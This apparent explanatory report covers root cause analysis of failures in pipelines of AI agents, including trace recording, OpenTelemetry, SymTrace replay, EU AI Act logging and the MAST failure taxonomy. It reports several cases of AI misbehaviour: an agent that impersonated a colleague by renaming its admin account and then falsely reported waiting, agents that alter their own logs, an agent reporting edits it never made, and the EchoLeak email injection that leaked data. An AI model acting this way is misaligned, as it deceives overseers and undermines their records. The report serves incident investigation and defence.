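# Root cause analysis of failures in pipelines of interacting AI agents

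## Agent pipelines, their failures and the meaning of root cause

Root cause analysis aims to find out how and why something went wrong, so that it does not happen again. *The problem with root cause analysis*, a critique from patient safety, notes that the name covers a range of tools rather than a single technique. Hospitals adopted the practice from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. It now also applies to failures in which several AI agents work on one task, pass their results to one another and produce a wrong outcome. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) observes that agents are moving from research prototypes into the core business of organisations, and gives loan approval at a bank as an example. If the bank approves a loan it should have refused, someone has to work out where the mistake came from.

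### Agents, tools and traces

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes it as stateless, with no lasting memory and no ability to act on anything outside the exchange. An *agent* is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. In a *tool call*, the model writes a structured request, such as a request to look up an order number, and ordinary software carries it out. The software returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose its next action. This loop can go on for hundreds of steps.

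An *agent pipeline* consists of several agents that pass work to one another to complete one task. Research papers usually call it a multi-agent system. Qi and colleagues explain that developers divide the work because it is hard to give one agent all the skills a large task needs without its instructions conflicting. A *handoff* is the message or file by which one agent passes work to another. Many pipelines have an *orchestrator*, an agent or program that divides the task, assigns the parts and collects the results.

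A *step* is one action by one agent, such as a message or a tool call. A *trace* (papers often say "trajectory") is the ordered record of all steps and results in one run. The simplest trace is a sequence of pairs, each naming the active agent and its action. Huo and colleagues want each entry to record the agent's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action it took, and what the environment returned, because the final output can look fine and many failures are visible only in the trace.

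### Three ways of coordinating agents

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, ran the same 200 web tasks on three systems: one coordinates its agents by conversation, one by a fixed workflow and one through a central orchestrator. The coordination method matters to an investigator because it determines what chose the next step and how much of the earlier work the next agent could see.

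AG2, an open-source framework whose original version derives from Microsoft's AutoGen, is an example of a conversational pipeline, in which agents share a chat and take turns. AG2's *Orchestration Patterns*, documentation for that original version, gives five rules for choosing the next speaker. The developer can write out every transition in advance, let a language model choose based on the messages, fix a rotation, draw at random, or leave the choice to a human. The documentation's example is a support desk with a triage agent, a technical agent and a general agent. Under the fixed rotation, a question about a faulty laptop goes from triage to the general agent because the developer's list puts the general agent second, even though the triage agent has instructions to send technical questions to the technical agent. The fault is in the list, so searching the trace for a badly behaved agent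 would not find it. AG2 also lets developers chain two-agent chats and carry a summary of each chat into the next, but a summary can omit information.

Another framework, CrewAI, illustrates the fixed workflow. According to its documentation page *Processes*, agents in a sequential process carry out a list of tasks in order, and the output of each task becomes context for the next. The developer can also specify which earlier outputs a task receives. Qi and colleagues see a trade-off in sequential designs in general: each agent's output is easy to trace, but an early mistake affects every later step. CrewAI also offers a hierarchical process, in which a manager agent assigns the tasks and reviews the results, so not every CrewAI pipeline is a fixed workflow.

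Magentic-One has a central orchestrator. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, built it at Microsoft Research with four agents under the orchestrator: one operates a web browser, one reads files, one writes code and one runs it. The last of these is plain software with no language model in it. On receiving a task, the orchestrator fills in a "task ledger" of given facts, facts to look up, facts to derive and educated guesses, and then writes a plan. Before each further step it answers five questions:

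- Is the request satisfied?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What instruction should that agent get?

A counter goes up whenever the team loops or stalls. Once it passes two, the orchestrator considers what may have gone wrong and rewrites the ledger and the plan, and all agents clear their contexts (the text they have been working from). *AgentX* (2025), which compares Magentic-One with other designs, reports that a Magentic-One agent passes on only its reflections on what its tools returned, so the next agent works from a paraphrase. Central control makes responsibilities clear, but a wrong entry in the ledger can mislead the whole team.

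These designs are not tied to particular products. Microsoft includes sequential, group-chat and orchestrated ("Magentic") patterns side by side in its Agent Framework.

### A constructed example: the late order

Consider a hypothetical online shop that handles complaints with a pipeline run by a central orchestrator. A customer's 200-euro order has arrived late. Under the shop's current rule, the customer is due a 20% refund, or 40 euros. Last year's rule set the refund at 50%.

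| Step | Who acts | What happens | What should have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Divides the task and assigns the parts | The same |
| 2 | Policy agent | Retrieves last year's rule (50%) | Retrieve the current rule (20%) |
| 3 | Orchestrator | Summarises the rule for the refund agent and drops its date | Pass the date on with the rule |
| 4 | Refund agent | Pays 100 euros, irreversibly | Pay 40 euros |
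| 5 | Checker | Confirms that a refund went out, but not its amount | Confirm the amount too |

The shop has lost 60 euros and has a trace that ends in a confirmation.

### Why the cause is hard to find

Suppose a bookkeeper notices the payment a month later. She sees the result of step 4, but the mistake entered at step 2. Engineers who work on dependable systems use three terms to separate a mistake from its visible result, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies them to agents. A *fault* is a candidate cause, an *error* is a deviation in the state of the system, and a *failure* is a breach of what the system was supposed to deliver. Here, the fault is retrieving the old rule, the error is the 50% then held in the pipeline's working notes, and the failure is the overpayment.

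The gap between a fault and its symptom can be much longer than two steps. In 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate, the faults typically entered in the first fifth of the run and surfaced much later. They also describe a run in a simulated software company where a single agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Someone who reads that trace from the end first sees an agent waiting for an answer, which looks reasonable.

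Nothing in the refund run raised an alarm. The search returned a genuine rule, the payment went through and the checker reported success. A traditional program often stops with an error message at the point of failure, but Huo and colleagues note that an agent can fail silently. A *silent failure* is a run that misses its goal without raising an error. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of eight weeks of incidents in one working agent system, describes a worse kind, which it calls "fail-plausible". An internal error leaks into the text that the model works from, and the model turns it into output that is fluent and fits the context but is false. The paper compares this with the "gray failures" of cloud computing, in which a service degrades while its monitors report good health. A fail-plausible failure differs in that it gives the operator a convincing false signal rather than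 no signal. The checker's message at step 5 is milder because it is true, but it is still likely to stop anyone from looking at the amount.

Several steps could also be the root cause. Steps 2, 3 and 5 went wrong, and step 4 is debatable. The refund agent correctly calculated 50% of 200, but whether it should have asked how old the rule was depends on its instructions. It helps to correct the steps one at a time.

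- With the current rule at step 2, the customer gets 40 euros, and neither the missing date nor the weak check does any harm.
- With the date intact at step 3, the refund agent might have noticed that the rule was out of date. It might also have paid anyway.
- With a proper check at step 5, the shop learns of the mistake at once, but the money has already gone.

This makes step 2 the best candidate, though only for this run. In another run, the policy agent may find the right rule and the refund agent may mistype the amount, and then the weak check is the fault that matters. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault in about a third of their failed runs. Qi and colleagues criticise most existing diagnostic methods for assuming that one cause produces one effect.

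Rerunning a failed task may reveal little about the original failure, because language models choose their words partly by chance and the second run may take a different path. The policy agent may retrieve the current rule this time, so that the refund comes to 40 euros even though the investigator has repaired nothing. Luan and colleagues show one task whose reruns ended in different types of failure, and sometimes in no visible failure. Across their 536 failed runs, a complete rerun reproduced the original failure only about two times in three, even though they had set the model's randomness setting to zero.

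A rerun can also do damage. It does not reverse the payment of the first 100 euros, so a careless rerun on the live payment system would pay the customer twice. Wang and colleagues cite research in which agents returned to an earlier saved state and repeated payments that had already gone through.

### Proximate causes, contributing factors and root causes

Accident investigators had to distinguish several kinds of cause long before there were AI agents. In NASA's (2017) mishap procedure, the interviewer reads each witness a statement before a formal interview. According to the statement, the investigation's purpose is to find the "proximate cause(s) and root cause(s)" and recommend ways to prevent similar mishaps, not to place blame or settle legal liability. The bracketed plurals allow for more than one cause of either kind.

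The *proximate cause* is the event that directly produced the failure. In the refund run, it is the payment of 100 euros at step 4. The proximate cause is easy to find but explains very little. *Learning From NASA Mishaps*, a set of slides on accident investigation, describes how investigators often stop after identifying the part or person that failed, the type of failure and the immediate cause. The underlying causes then remain and can produce similar accidents. The slides trace a chain from the proximate cause through intermediate causes to a root cause in the organisation.

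A *contributing factor* is a condition that helped to cause the failure, whether or not it was enough alone. The missing date is one. Whether the weak check is one depends on how the failure is defined. The check came after the payment, so it cannot have contributed to the overpayment itself. But if the failure is "the shop overpaid and nobody noticed for a month", the check is one of the main factors. Much of the disagreement over causes may come from disagreement over what the failure was, so it helps to write that down first.

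The *root cause* is the cause that an investigation names as the one to fix, so investigators can name different root causes for the same failure. One may name the policy agent's choice of rule. Another may ask why last year's rule was still there to find, and a third why nobody had the job of removing it. Each answer goes further back than the one before, and the trace doesn't show where to stop. Some safety researchers conclude that root causes do not exist, and that accidents come from several factors, none of which would have been enough without the others. Whether or not they are right in general, the refund failure is hard to attribute to a single cause, because the wrong rule had to be available, the policy agent had to choose it, and the refund agent had to be able to pay without anyone comparing the amount with the current rule.

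### Three questions to keep apart

"What was the cause?" can stand for at least three different questions, and they call for different evidence.

*Failure attribution* is the task of identifying which agent failed in a particular run and at which step. Here, it was the policy agent at step 2. An investigator can often make good progress using only the trace, but the earliest wrong step may not be the one whose correction would have made the run succeed.

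*Why did the system allow it?* is a question about design, so the investigator has to look at instructions, stored documents, permissions and the order of work, much of which is not in the trace. In the refund case, the policy agent could access the old rule, the summary did not have to include a date, and the only check came after an irreversible payment. The investigator could also find out what the checker was told to do. If it was told only to confirm that a refund had gone out, it did its job, and the weakness lies with whoever wrote the instructions.

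Answering *What change would prevent it?* requires a prediction. The shop could delete the old rule, which would prevent this mistake but few others. It could require a date on every rule that passes between agents, which helps only if the receiving agent uses the date. Or it could hold each payment until someone has compared the amount with the current rule. Microsoft's framework supports this last option with tools that pause the workflow until a human approves. A hold would catch mistyped amounts as well as outdated rules, but it would slow refunds and take up someone's time. Of the three, it looks like the best protection against an irreversible loss, even though the trouble did not begin at step 4.

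Predictions of this kind are hard to verify, because knowing whether a safeguard would have prevented a failure requires running the agents again with the safeguard in place. Wang and colleagues judged which safeguards would have reached the fault in each of their 95 runs, and they acknowledge that these are judgments. Their results also show that correctly identifying the faulty step can lead to a poor repair. A natural remedy is to restore the agent to the moment just before that step and let it continue. In 56 of the 95 runs, by their assessment, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, and the restored agent would have gone wrong in the same way.

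## Records an investigator needs

The bookkeeper who finds the 100-euro payment starts with a line on a bank statement. How far back she can trace the payment depends on what the pipeline recorded at the time. Asking the policy agent why it chose the old rule would not help, because the model has no memory of the run and its answer would be newly generated text rather than a recollection.

### What to record at each step

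Each step's record should include the full prompt and context, the model's version and settings, its output, any tool calls and their results, the parent step (the one that started it), and the state of any outside system the agent read or changed. If any of these is missing, an investigator won't be able to answer some question about the refund run.

| Missing item | Question that nobody can then answer |
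|---|---|
| Full prompt and context | Did the refund agent see only the summary, or did it also see the original rule with its date? |
| Model version and settings | Did the policy agent start to pick old rules after a model update? |
| Output | Did the orchestrator leave out the date, or did the software that carries its messages cut it off? |
| Tool call and result | Did the policy agent's search return both rules, or only last year's? |
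| Parent step | If the shop was handling several complaints at once, which summary led to this payment? |
| State of outside systems | Was the current rule already in the document store when the policy agent searched? |

An investigator needs the tool result to know what to repair at step 2. If the search returned both rules, the policy agent chose the wrong one and its instructions may need work. If the search returned only the old rule, the agent had no other rule to use, and the fault lies in the search index or the document store.

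The state of outside systems is easy to overlook because anyone can still inspect those systems later. Suppose a colleague uploaded the current rule an hour after the refund. An investigator who repeats the search today would find that rule at the top of the results and wrongly conclude that the policy agent ignored it. To prevent this, the shop would have to record the version of each document the agent retrieved and what else the document store contained at the time.

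A model's version is hard to record because the name alone does not identify it. Luan and colleagues requested all their responses under the name "deepseek-v4-flash", but they note that this does not verify which version the server ran. Versions can differ a lot. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recall an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. The cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. A log that contains only "GPT-4o" would not distinguish runs before the update from runs after it.

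Ezell and colleagues also want developers to keep the reasoning that many models write out before they act. In the refund run, this text might show that the policy agent assumed the first search result was the current rule. They warn that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced an output, so an investigator should treat it as a lead and check it against the other records.

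### Full traces against partial ones

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much diagnosis worsens when part of the trace is missing. They ran three systems on public test tasks: Magentic-One, Captain-Agent (which assembles a new team of agents for each task) and SWE-Agent (a single software-repair agent whose modules they treated as separate components). Of 380 runs, 220 failed. A small program placed between the agents and the language model copied every request and response, so the researchers did not have to change the agents.

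Three annotators experienced in building such systems read the complete traces. For each failure, they named the responsible component and the step at which the failure became inevitable. Their independent first labels agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They settled the doubtful cases by discussion.

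In the test, the researchers asked a language model, GPT-4o, to find the same component and step. They gave it the correct answer to the task and let it open individual steps of the trace as needed. They repeated the test without the inputs (everything the agent had received before it acted), without the metadata (the task description, the agents' configuration and the system's design), and without either.

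| What GPT-4o could read | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The paper's headline figure, a 76% improvement in finding the step, is the relative gain from 17% with outputs alone to 30% with full traces. In absolute terms, GPT-4o found the right step in 13 more failures out of every hundred when it had the full trace, but it still named the wrong step in seven out of ten. When it had to read the whole record at once, it found the right step in 28% of failures with full traces and 16% with outputs alone.

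This is probably because a list of outputs shows the order of events but not what each agent knew. An output-only trace of the refund run would contain the orchestrator's undated summary and the decision to pay 100 euros. It would not show whether the refund agent had also received the dated rule through shared notes. If it had, step 4 would look much worse. Chen and colleagues also reviewed 184 failures in Who&When, an earlier collection that holds only outputs, and judged that a developer could not reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of them.

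The annotators had the full traces when they set the labels, so a method that read less was bound to do somewhat worse. The size of the gap is more informative, but it was measured on three systems with one rather old model. Newer models may well score higher on both full and partial traces, but they still couldn't recover a date missing from the records.

### Spans and trace identifiers

Engineers could already follow one request through many programs before they built agent pipelines. Each program writes *spans*. A span is the record of one operation, with a name, a start and end time, and labelled values called attributes. It also includes its own identifier, the identifier of its parent span, and a trace identifier shared by all spans from the same request. Software can then gather all spans with the same trace identifier and arrange them in a tree.

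OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains a common format for such records. Its conventions for generative AI fix the names of operations and attributes, so that one tool can read traces from many frameworks. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls ("chat") and tool calls ("execute_tool"), and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the creation and invocation of agents. A later version added a span for a whole workflow. The refund run would look roughly like this:

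```
invoke_workflow late_order
├─ chat                            (orchestrator divides the task)
├─ invoke_agent policy_agent
│  ├─ chat
│  └─ execute_tool search_rules
├─ chat                            (orchestrator summarises the rule)
├─ invoke_agent refund_agent
│  ├─ chat
│  └─ execute_tool pay_refund
└─ invoke_agent checker
   ├─ chat
   └─ execute_tool look_up_refund
```

With the default settings, this tree contains almost nothing about the refund itself. OpenTelemetry requires the names of the operation and the provider, and the name of the requested model where it is available. It recommends recording settings such as temperature (the model's randomness setting) and the name of the model that responded. Prompts, outputs, system instructions, tool arguments and tool results are recorded only if the user turns them on. A shop that kept the defaults could see that the policy agent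 searched for a rule, that the refund agent called the payment tool, and that every call succeeded, but it would not find "50%" or "100 euros". Even the least detailed traces in Chen and colleagues' experiment included the outputs.

OpenTelemetry leaves the content out by default because it is often sensitive and large. Developers can record it on the spans, which suits testing, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with a lot of data or sensitive data, because the store can have its own access rules.

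Busy services often keep only a sample of their traces, so even the bare tree may be missing. A rule that keeps only traces with errors would discard the refund run, because no operation in it returned an error. OpenTelemetry's design for external storage helps because software following it should upload the content even when the sampler discards the span.

OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions were still unfinished in late 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June and had made no official release from it by 21 August. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) reports that on 4 December everything there was still marked "Development", which means that names can change, and that content capture was still off by default. According to Greptime's version history (2026), version 1.37 had already replaced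 the attribute "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", so a search for only one of these names can miss part of an archive that spans the change. An investigator should therefore find out which version of the conventions a trace follows.

Connecting each new framework to OpenTelemetry takes "substantial engineering time", according to the project's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), which describes a trial in which a team of agents does much of the work and engineers review the result. Until a framework is connected, its steps may be missing from an otherwise complete trace.

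### Why a flat log cannot replace the graph

The tree shows which operation started which, but not which operation used which result. In the refund run, the workflow started both the policy agent and the refund agent, so they appear side by side, and nothing in the tree connects the payment to the search that supplied the 50%. Developers can add links between spans, but they have to do it deliberately.

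SymTrace, the recording and replay system by Luan and colleagues, stores these connections explicitly. It saves each run as a bundle of six parts:

S = ⟨T, s₀, c, G, O, R⟩

- **T** is the task, here the customer's complaint.
- **s₀** is the initial state, as far as the recording represents it: an order that arrived late and no refund yet.
- **c** is the configuration in which the pipeline ran, such as its models and settings.
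- **G = (V, E)** is the dependency graph. V is the set of events. E is the set of arrows between them, and an arrow means that one event needed data from another or that one event controlled whether another took place.
- **O = (v₁, …, vₙ)** is the order in which the events actually occurred.
- **R** holds the recorded results. For a model call, this means the full prompt and messages, the model configuration, the tool descriptions, the expected format and the response. For a tool call, it means the tool's identity, its arguments, what it returned and details of the execution.

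An event can depend only on earlier events, so if (vᵢ, vⱼ) is in E, then i < j. But an earlier event may have no influence on a later one, so a flat log, which amounts to O with the results attached, cannot replace G. The five steps of the refund run form ten pairs of an earlier and a later step. Each pair may or may not have an arrow, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different graphs fit the same five-line log. Common sense rules out most of them in a run this short, but it helps much less with hundreds of steps.

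Suppose the orchestrator had also asked a delivery agent how late the parcel was, and the answer arrived just before the orchestrator wrote its summary. A flat log would list the delivery check right before the summary, so a reader might suspect that a long delay led to the higher rate. In the graph, the investigator follows the arrows back from the payment to the summary. If no arrow connects the delivery check to the summary, she can leave it aside.

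The graph cannot replace the order, O, either. If two agents each write a refund rate into the same shared notes, and neither depends on the other, the graph doesn't show which wrote first. The refund agent reads the rate written last, and only O shows which agent wrote it. SymTrace also stores each pass through a loop as a separate event, so a third search does not merge with the first.

An arrow shows only that a result could have influenced a later step. A model that receives ten documents may rely on just one of them. To find out whether a particular input mattered, an investigator has to change it and rerun the pipeline. Luan and colleagues built the format for this purpose, and replaying from it reproduced the original failure in 81% of attempts, more often than complete reruns did. Exact replay may also require the state of any random-number generator the program uses.

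The recorded results restore what the agents saw, but not the state of outside systems. A stored "payment successful" message lets a replayed refund agent continue without paying anyone. Luan and colleagues note that replaying the success message of a write operation does not recreate the written object in a live system. They did not exclude failures that depended on outside state from their evaluation, and they say SymTrace's guarantees do not cover any resulting variation. For the refund pipeline, the shop would need a snapshot of the rule store and the payment account as well as the bundle.

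### What to keep and what to report

Investigators outside the company may also need to understand the failure, but they cannot receive every record. Ezell and colleagues therefore distinguish information that belongs in an incident report from information that developers and deployers (the organisations that put an agent to use) should keep and give to investigators on request. They derive these items from their framework of possible causes, which covers the system, its context and the agent's errors.

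| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the relevant parts that are not sensitive | All inputs and outputs of every model and component, including reasoning, with timestamps, location data, anonymised user and session identifiers, and component identifiers |
| System | Links to public documentation; exact model and system version; non-sensitive settings such as temperature and random seeds | Documentation of design, training, evaluation and safeguards; a change log for each version |
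| Tools | Which tools and versions; what they can do and reach; instructions, access requirements and use of personal data | What the agent did or attempted; what the tool returned; how the agent got access; the tool's state before, during and after; errors |

For severe incidents, they also want developers to give investigators secure access to the system itself, in the same version and environment.

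Ezell and colleagues illustrate the problem of missing records with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data. From public information, they could tell that the software around the model had not filtered out the instructions, but not whether the model mistook them for a request from the user or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. These two failures probably need different fixes. To tell which occurred, an investigator would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning text. They would need the change log to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

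How long logs are kept matters as much as what they contain. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. The bookkeeper noticed the refund after a month, so the model provider's copy could already have been gone. Ezell and colleagues propose that companies keep logs for a default period, extend it when an investigation begins, and set a longer period from the start where incidents are more likely or more serious. Their examples include financial decisions and online purchases, and a pipeline that pays refunds seems similar enough to qualify.

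The paper proposes all this but does not test it in an investigation with full access. The list includes identifiers and timestamps but no record of which step used which result, so a company that follows it for an agent pipeline would still need something like SymTrace's graph.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) makes some of these recommendations mandatory, but the four most relevant articles apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include a system that a bank uses to judge whether a person can repay a loan, but probably not the refund pipeline.

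Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists required contents, such as the time of each use and the database searched, only for remote biometric identification. It does not mention prompts, tool results or dependencies, so a log might satisfy Article 12 and still lack the information needed to answer most questions about a run like the refund.

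Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name, to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, again only for logs under their control. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must also inform the provider first, and then the authorities and any importer or distributor.

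Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report to the authorities once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first, which helps because 15 days is a short time to find a cause.

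The provider then has to investigate. Before it informs the authorities, it must not alter the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Well-meaning engineers who rush to rewrite a faulty prompt could break this rule, and they would also destroy evidence they need themselves.

The start dates for these duties may have changed. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, including credit assessment, and 2 August 2027 for those built into products that already fall under EU safety rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, respectively. A lender therefore has to check whether the postponement has become law, and in what form, to know whether the four articles bind it in December 2026.

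### Privacy, cost and logs held by different companies

A complete log of the refund run contains the customer's name, address, order and complaint. Chen and colleagues mostly avoided this privacy problem by using public test tasks and a browser with no personal history, and they still filtered the traces for personal identifiers and inspected each one by hand. A shop with real customers has to redact its logs. The customer's name has no bearing on the overpayment and can be removed, but the investigator needs the date on the rule. Replacing identifiers consistently works better than deleting them, because if "customer 17" stands for the same person at every step, an investigator can still see whether the refund agent paid the right person.

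Logs that store every prompt in full grow quickly because each new prompt often repeats the conversation so far. If every call adds the same amount of text, a log of n full prompts takes up (n + 1)/2 times as much space as one that stores each new piece once. Magentic-One averaged 29.3 model calls per run in Chen and colleagues' data, which gives a factor of about 15. A log can avoid most of this growth by storing each piece of text once and listing, for every call, which pieces the model received and in what order. This keeps the information that made the difference in their experiment.

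Neither measure helps with records that belong to someone else. The shop may hold the orchestrator's log, while the model provider has the record of which model version ran and the payment company has the record of when the money left. If the payment company does not store the shop's trace identifier, the investigator must match the two logs by time and amount, which is unreliable when many customers receive similar refunds. Even the recorded name of the model provider can be wrong. OpenTelemetry warns that this name is based on the information available to the recording software, since some services pass requests on to other companies' models.

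Ezell and colleagues found no secure, dedicated infrastructure for sharing such data between organisations, and say that confidentiality agreements and uncertainty about liability discourage companies from trying. Technical access to traces has improved somewhat. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic began a public beta in October 2026 that lets developers export traces to their own monitoring tools, including traces from agents that Anthropic hosts. For the shop, the most practical course is probably to collect what it can during the run and write access to the remaining logs into its contracts, since asking for them after an incident may be too late.

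### Keeping logs where agents cannot write

Everything so far assumes that the log is accurate. An agent that can write to its own log can damage it without intending to deceive, for example by deleting old files to free up disk space. It can also change the log to hide something. Altered transcripts complicated the investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

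In a log that identified agents by display name, later messages from the agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" would have appeared to come from a colleague. The recording software should assign identifiers that the agents cannot change.

The log is safest when separate software writes it, using credentials that no agent holds, to a store that allows new entries but not changes or deletions. The program that Chen and colleagues placed between the agents and the model is a suitable recording point, because each request passes through it before the agent receives a response. SymTrace adds content hashes, short fingerprints that change when the content changes, to check the steps it replays. Hashes can also expose tampering, but only if the agent cannot rewrite them along with the log.

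A protected log can still be incomplete. A program that monitors traffic to the model misses connections that an agent's script makes directly to another service, so the shop would also have to record network connections or block the ones it cannot record. A protected log can also contain false statements. The checker's message that a refund went out is text that a model produced, and it may be false however securely the shop stores it. The payment company's record of 100 euros is better evidence, because none of the agents wrote it.

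## Types of failure found in multi-agent traces

Two investigators reading the same trace may describe the same mistake in different words, which makes it hard to count how often it happens. Researchers have therefore drawn up taxonomies, which list and define types of failure. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) by reading traces of existing agent systems. Much of the later work refers back to MAST.

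### Building MAST

Cemri and colleagues identified types of failure using grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers develop categories from the material instead of choosing them in advance. Six experts read about 150 traces averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. The traces came from five frameworks: ChatDev and MetaGPT, which simulate software companies; HyperAgent, which repairs bugs; AppWorld, which gives agents mock versions of everyday apps; and AG2, which was used for maths problems. The experts named the faulty behaviour they saw, compared the names across systems, and stopped when more traces showed no new types.

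Three annotators then tested the draft taxonomy. In each round they independently labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements, and added, merged or removed failure types. After three rounds their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. That is high, but they had worked out the definitions together, so newcomers might agree less. Agreement was 0.79 on traces from OpenManus and Magentic-One, two frameworks that were not used to build the taxonomy.

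For the larger collection, the researchers gave OpenAI's o1 model the definitions, some labelled examples and one trace at a time. Its kappa against the human experts was 0.77, and its accuracy was 94%. The accuracy figure overstates how well o1 detected failures, because most failure types are absent from most traces. The published scores imply that only about 16% of the possible labels applied, so a labeller that never reported a failure would have been right about 84% of the time. The model's error rates are more informative. It missed 23% of the failures the experts had marked, and about 17% of those it reported were not on the experts' list.

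Cemri and colleagues used this labeller on 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, including runs that succeeded. The paper's first version, from March 2025, called the taxonomy MASFT and relied on the smaller set of traces from five frameworks. MASFT already had 14 failure types, or "modes", with step repetition the most frequent. The category now called "system design issues" was called "specification issues" in earlier work.

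### The 14 modes and their frequencies

MAST sorts the modes into three categories. System design issues (modes 1.1 to 1.5) make up 44.2% of all labels, inter-agent misalignment (2.1 to 2.6) 32.4%, and task verification (3.1 to 3.3) 23.5%. Most of the examples below come from the paper's traces.

| Mode | Share of labels | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | 11.8% | Asked for a word game without a fixed word list, ChatDev writes one with a fixed list |
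| 1.2 Disobey role specification | 1.5% | A "chief product officer" ends a discussion without the "chief executive's" consent |
| 1.3 Step repetition | 15.7% | A planner writes the same analysis of a bug twice |
| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | 2.8% | An agent replaces a missing software library, then tries to use the missing one again |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% | An agent keeps demanding an answer to a maths problem that lacks the necessary numbers |
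| 2.1 Conversation reset | 2.2% | A dialogue starts over and loses its progress |
| 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | 6.8% | An agent that needs an access token uses a password instead |
| 2.3 Task derailment | 7.4% | Asked how much a man spent, the agents find the sum, then answer with the money he has left |
| 2.4 Information withholding | 0.85% | A phone agent does not pass on the required username format, and logins keep failing |
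| 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | 1.9% | An agent accepts a colleague's correct answer of 49 hours and still submits 14 |
| 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | 13.2% | An agent works out how to fix a bug but leaves the fix out of its report |
| 3.1 Premature termination | 6.2% | An editing agent reports a change that it never made |
| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | Reviewers check that a chess program compiles, but not that it follows the rules of chess |
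| 3.3 Incorrect verification | 9.1% | Tests of another chess program leave out the movement limits of most pieces |

The first figure for step repetition, 15.7%, must be a share of all labels, not of runs. The paper calls its percentages "prevalence", but they add up to 100%. A second table in the paper confirms this reading. The labeller found step repetition in 327 of the 400 runs that used open-source models, but 15.7% of all 1,642 runs would be only about 258.

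The shares also depend on which systems and models the researchers chose. The 200 runs with CodeLlama-7b, a small model from 2023, averaged about seven labels each, while the 200 with the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 2.5. With the same model and tasks, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two categories but 1.56 times as many in verification. Labeling a pipeline's own traces is a better way to learn how it fails than relying on the overall percentages, especially as the models in the collection are now old.

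### The refund run under MAST

The refund run has only five steps, but labels from all three categories fit it.

| Step | Possible label | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| 2: policy agent retrieves last year's rule | 1.1 Disobey task specification | Whether it was told to find the current rule, and whether the search returned that rule |
| 3: orchestrator drops the date | 2.4 Information withholding, or 1.4 Loss of conversation history | Whether the date was still in its context when it wrote the summary |
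| 4: refund agent pays 100 euros | 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | Whether an undated rule should have struck it as incomplete |
| 5: checker ignores the amount | 3.2 No or incomplete verification, or 3.3 Incorrect verification | Whether the amount was part of its job |

Several of these choices depend on the prompts, contexts and tool results, so a log that omits them would make the labelling partly guesswork. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that missing information can look the same whether an agent withheld it, ignored it or lost it from its context.

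Step 2 is the best candidate for the cause of the overpayment, but MAST fits this step worst because its list has no failure mode for a document store that returns only an outdated document. The MAST paper does not claim that the list is complete, and it deliberately focuses on failures that better design, coordination or checking could reduce.

### What happened when the researchers changed the systems

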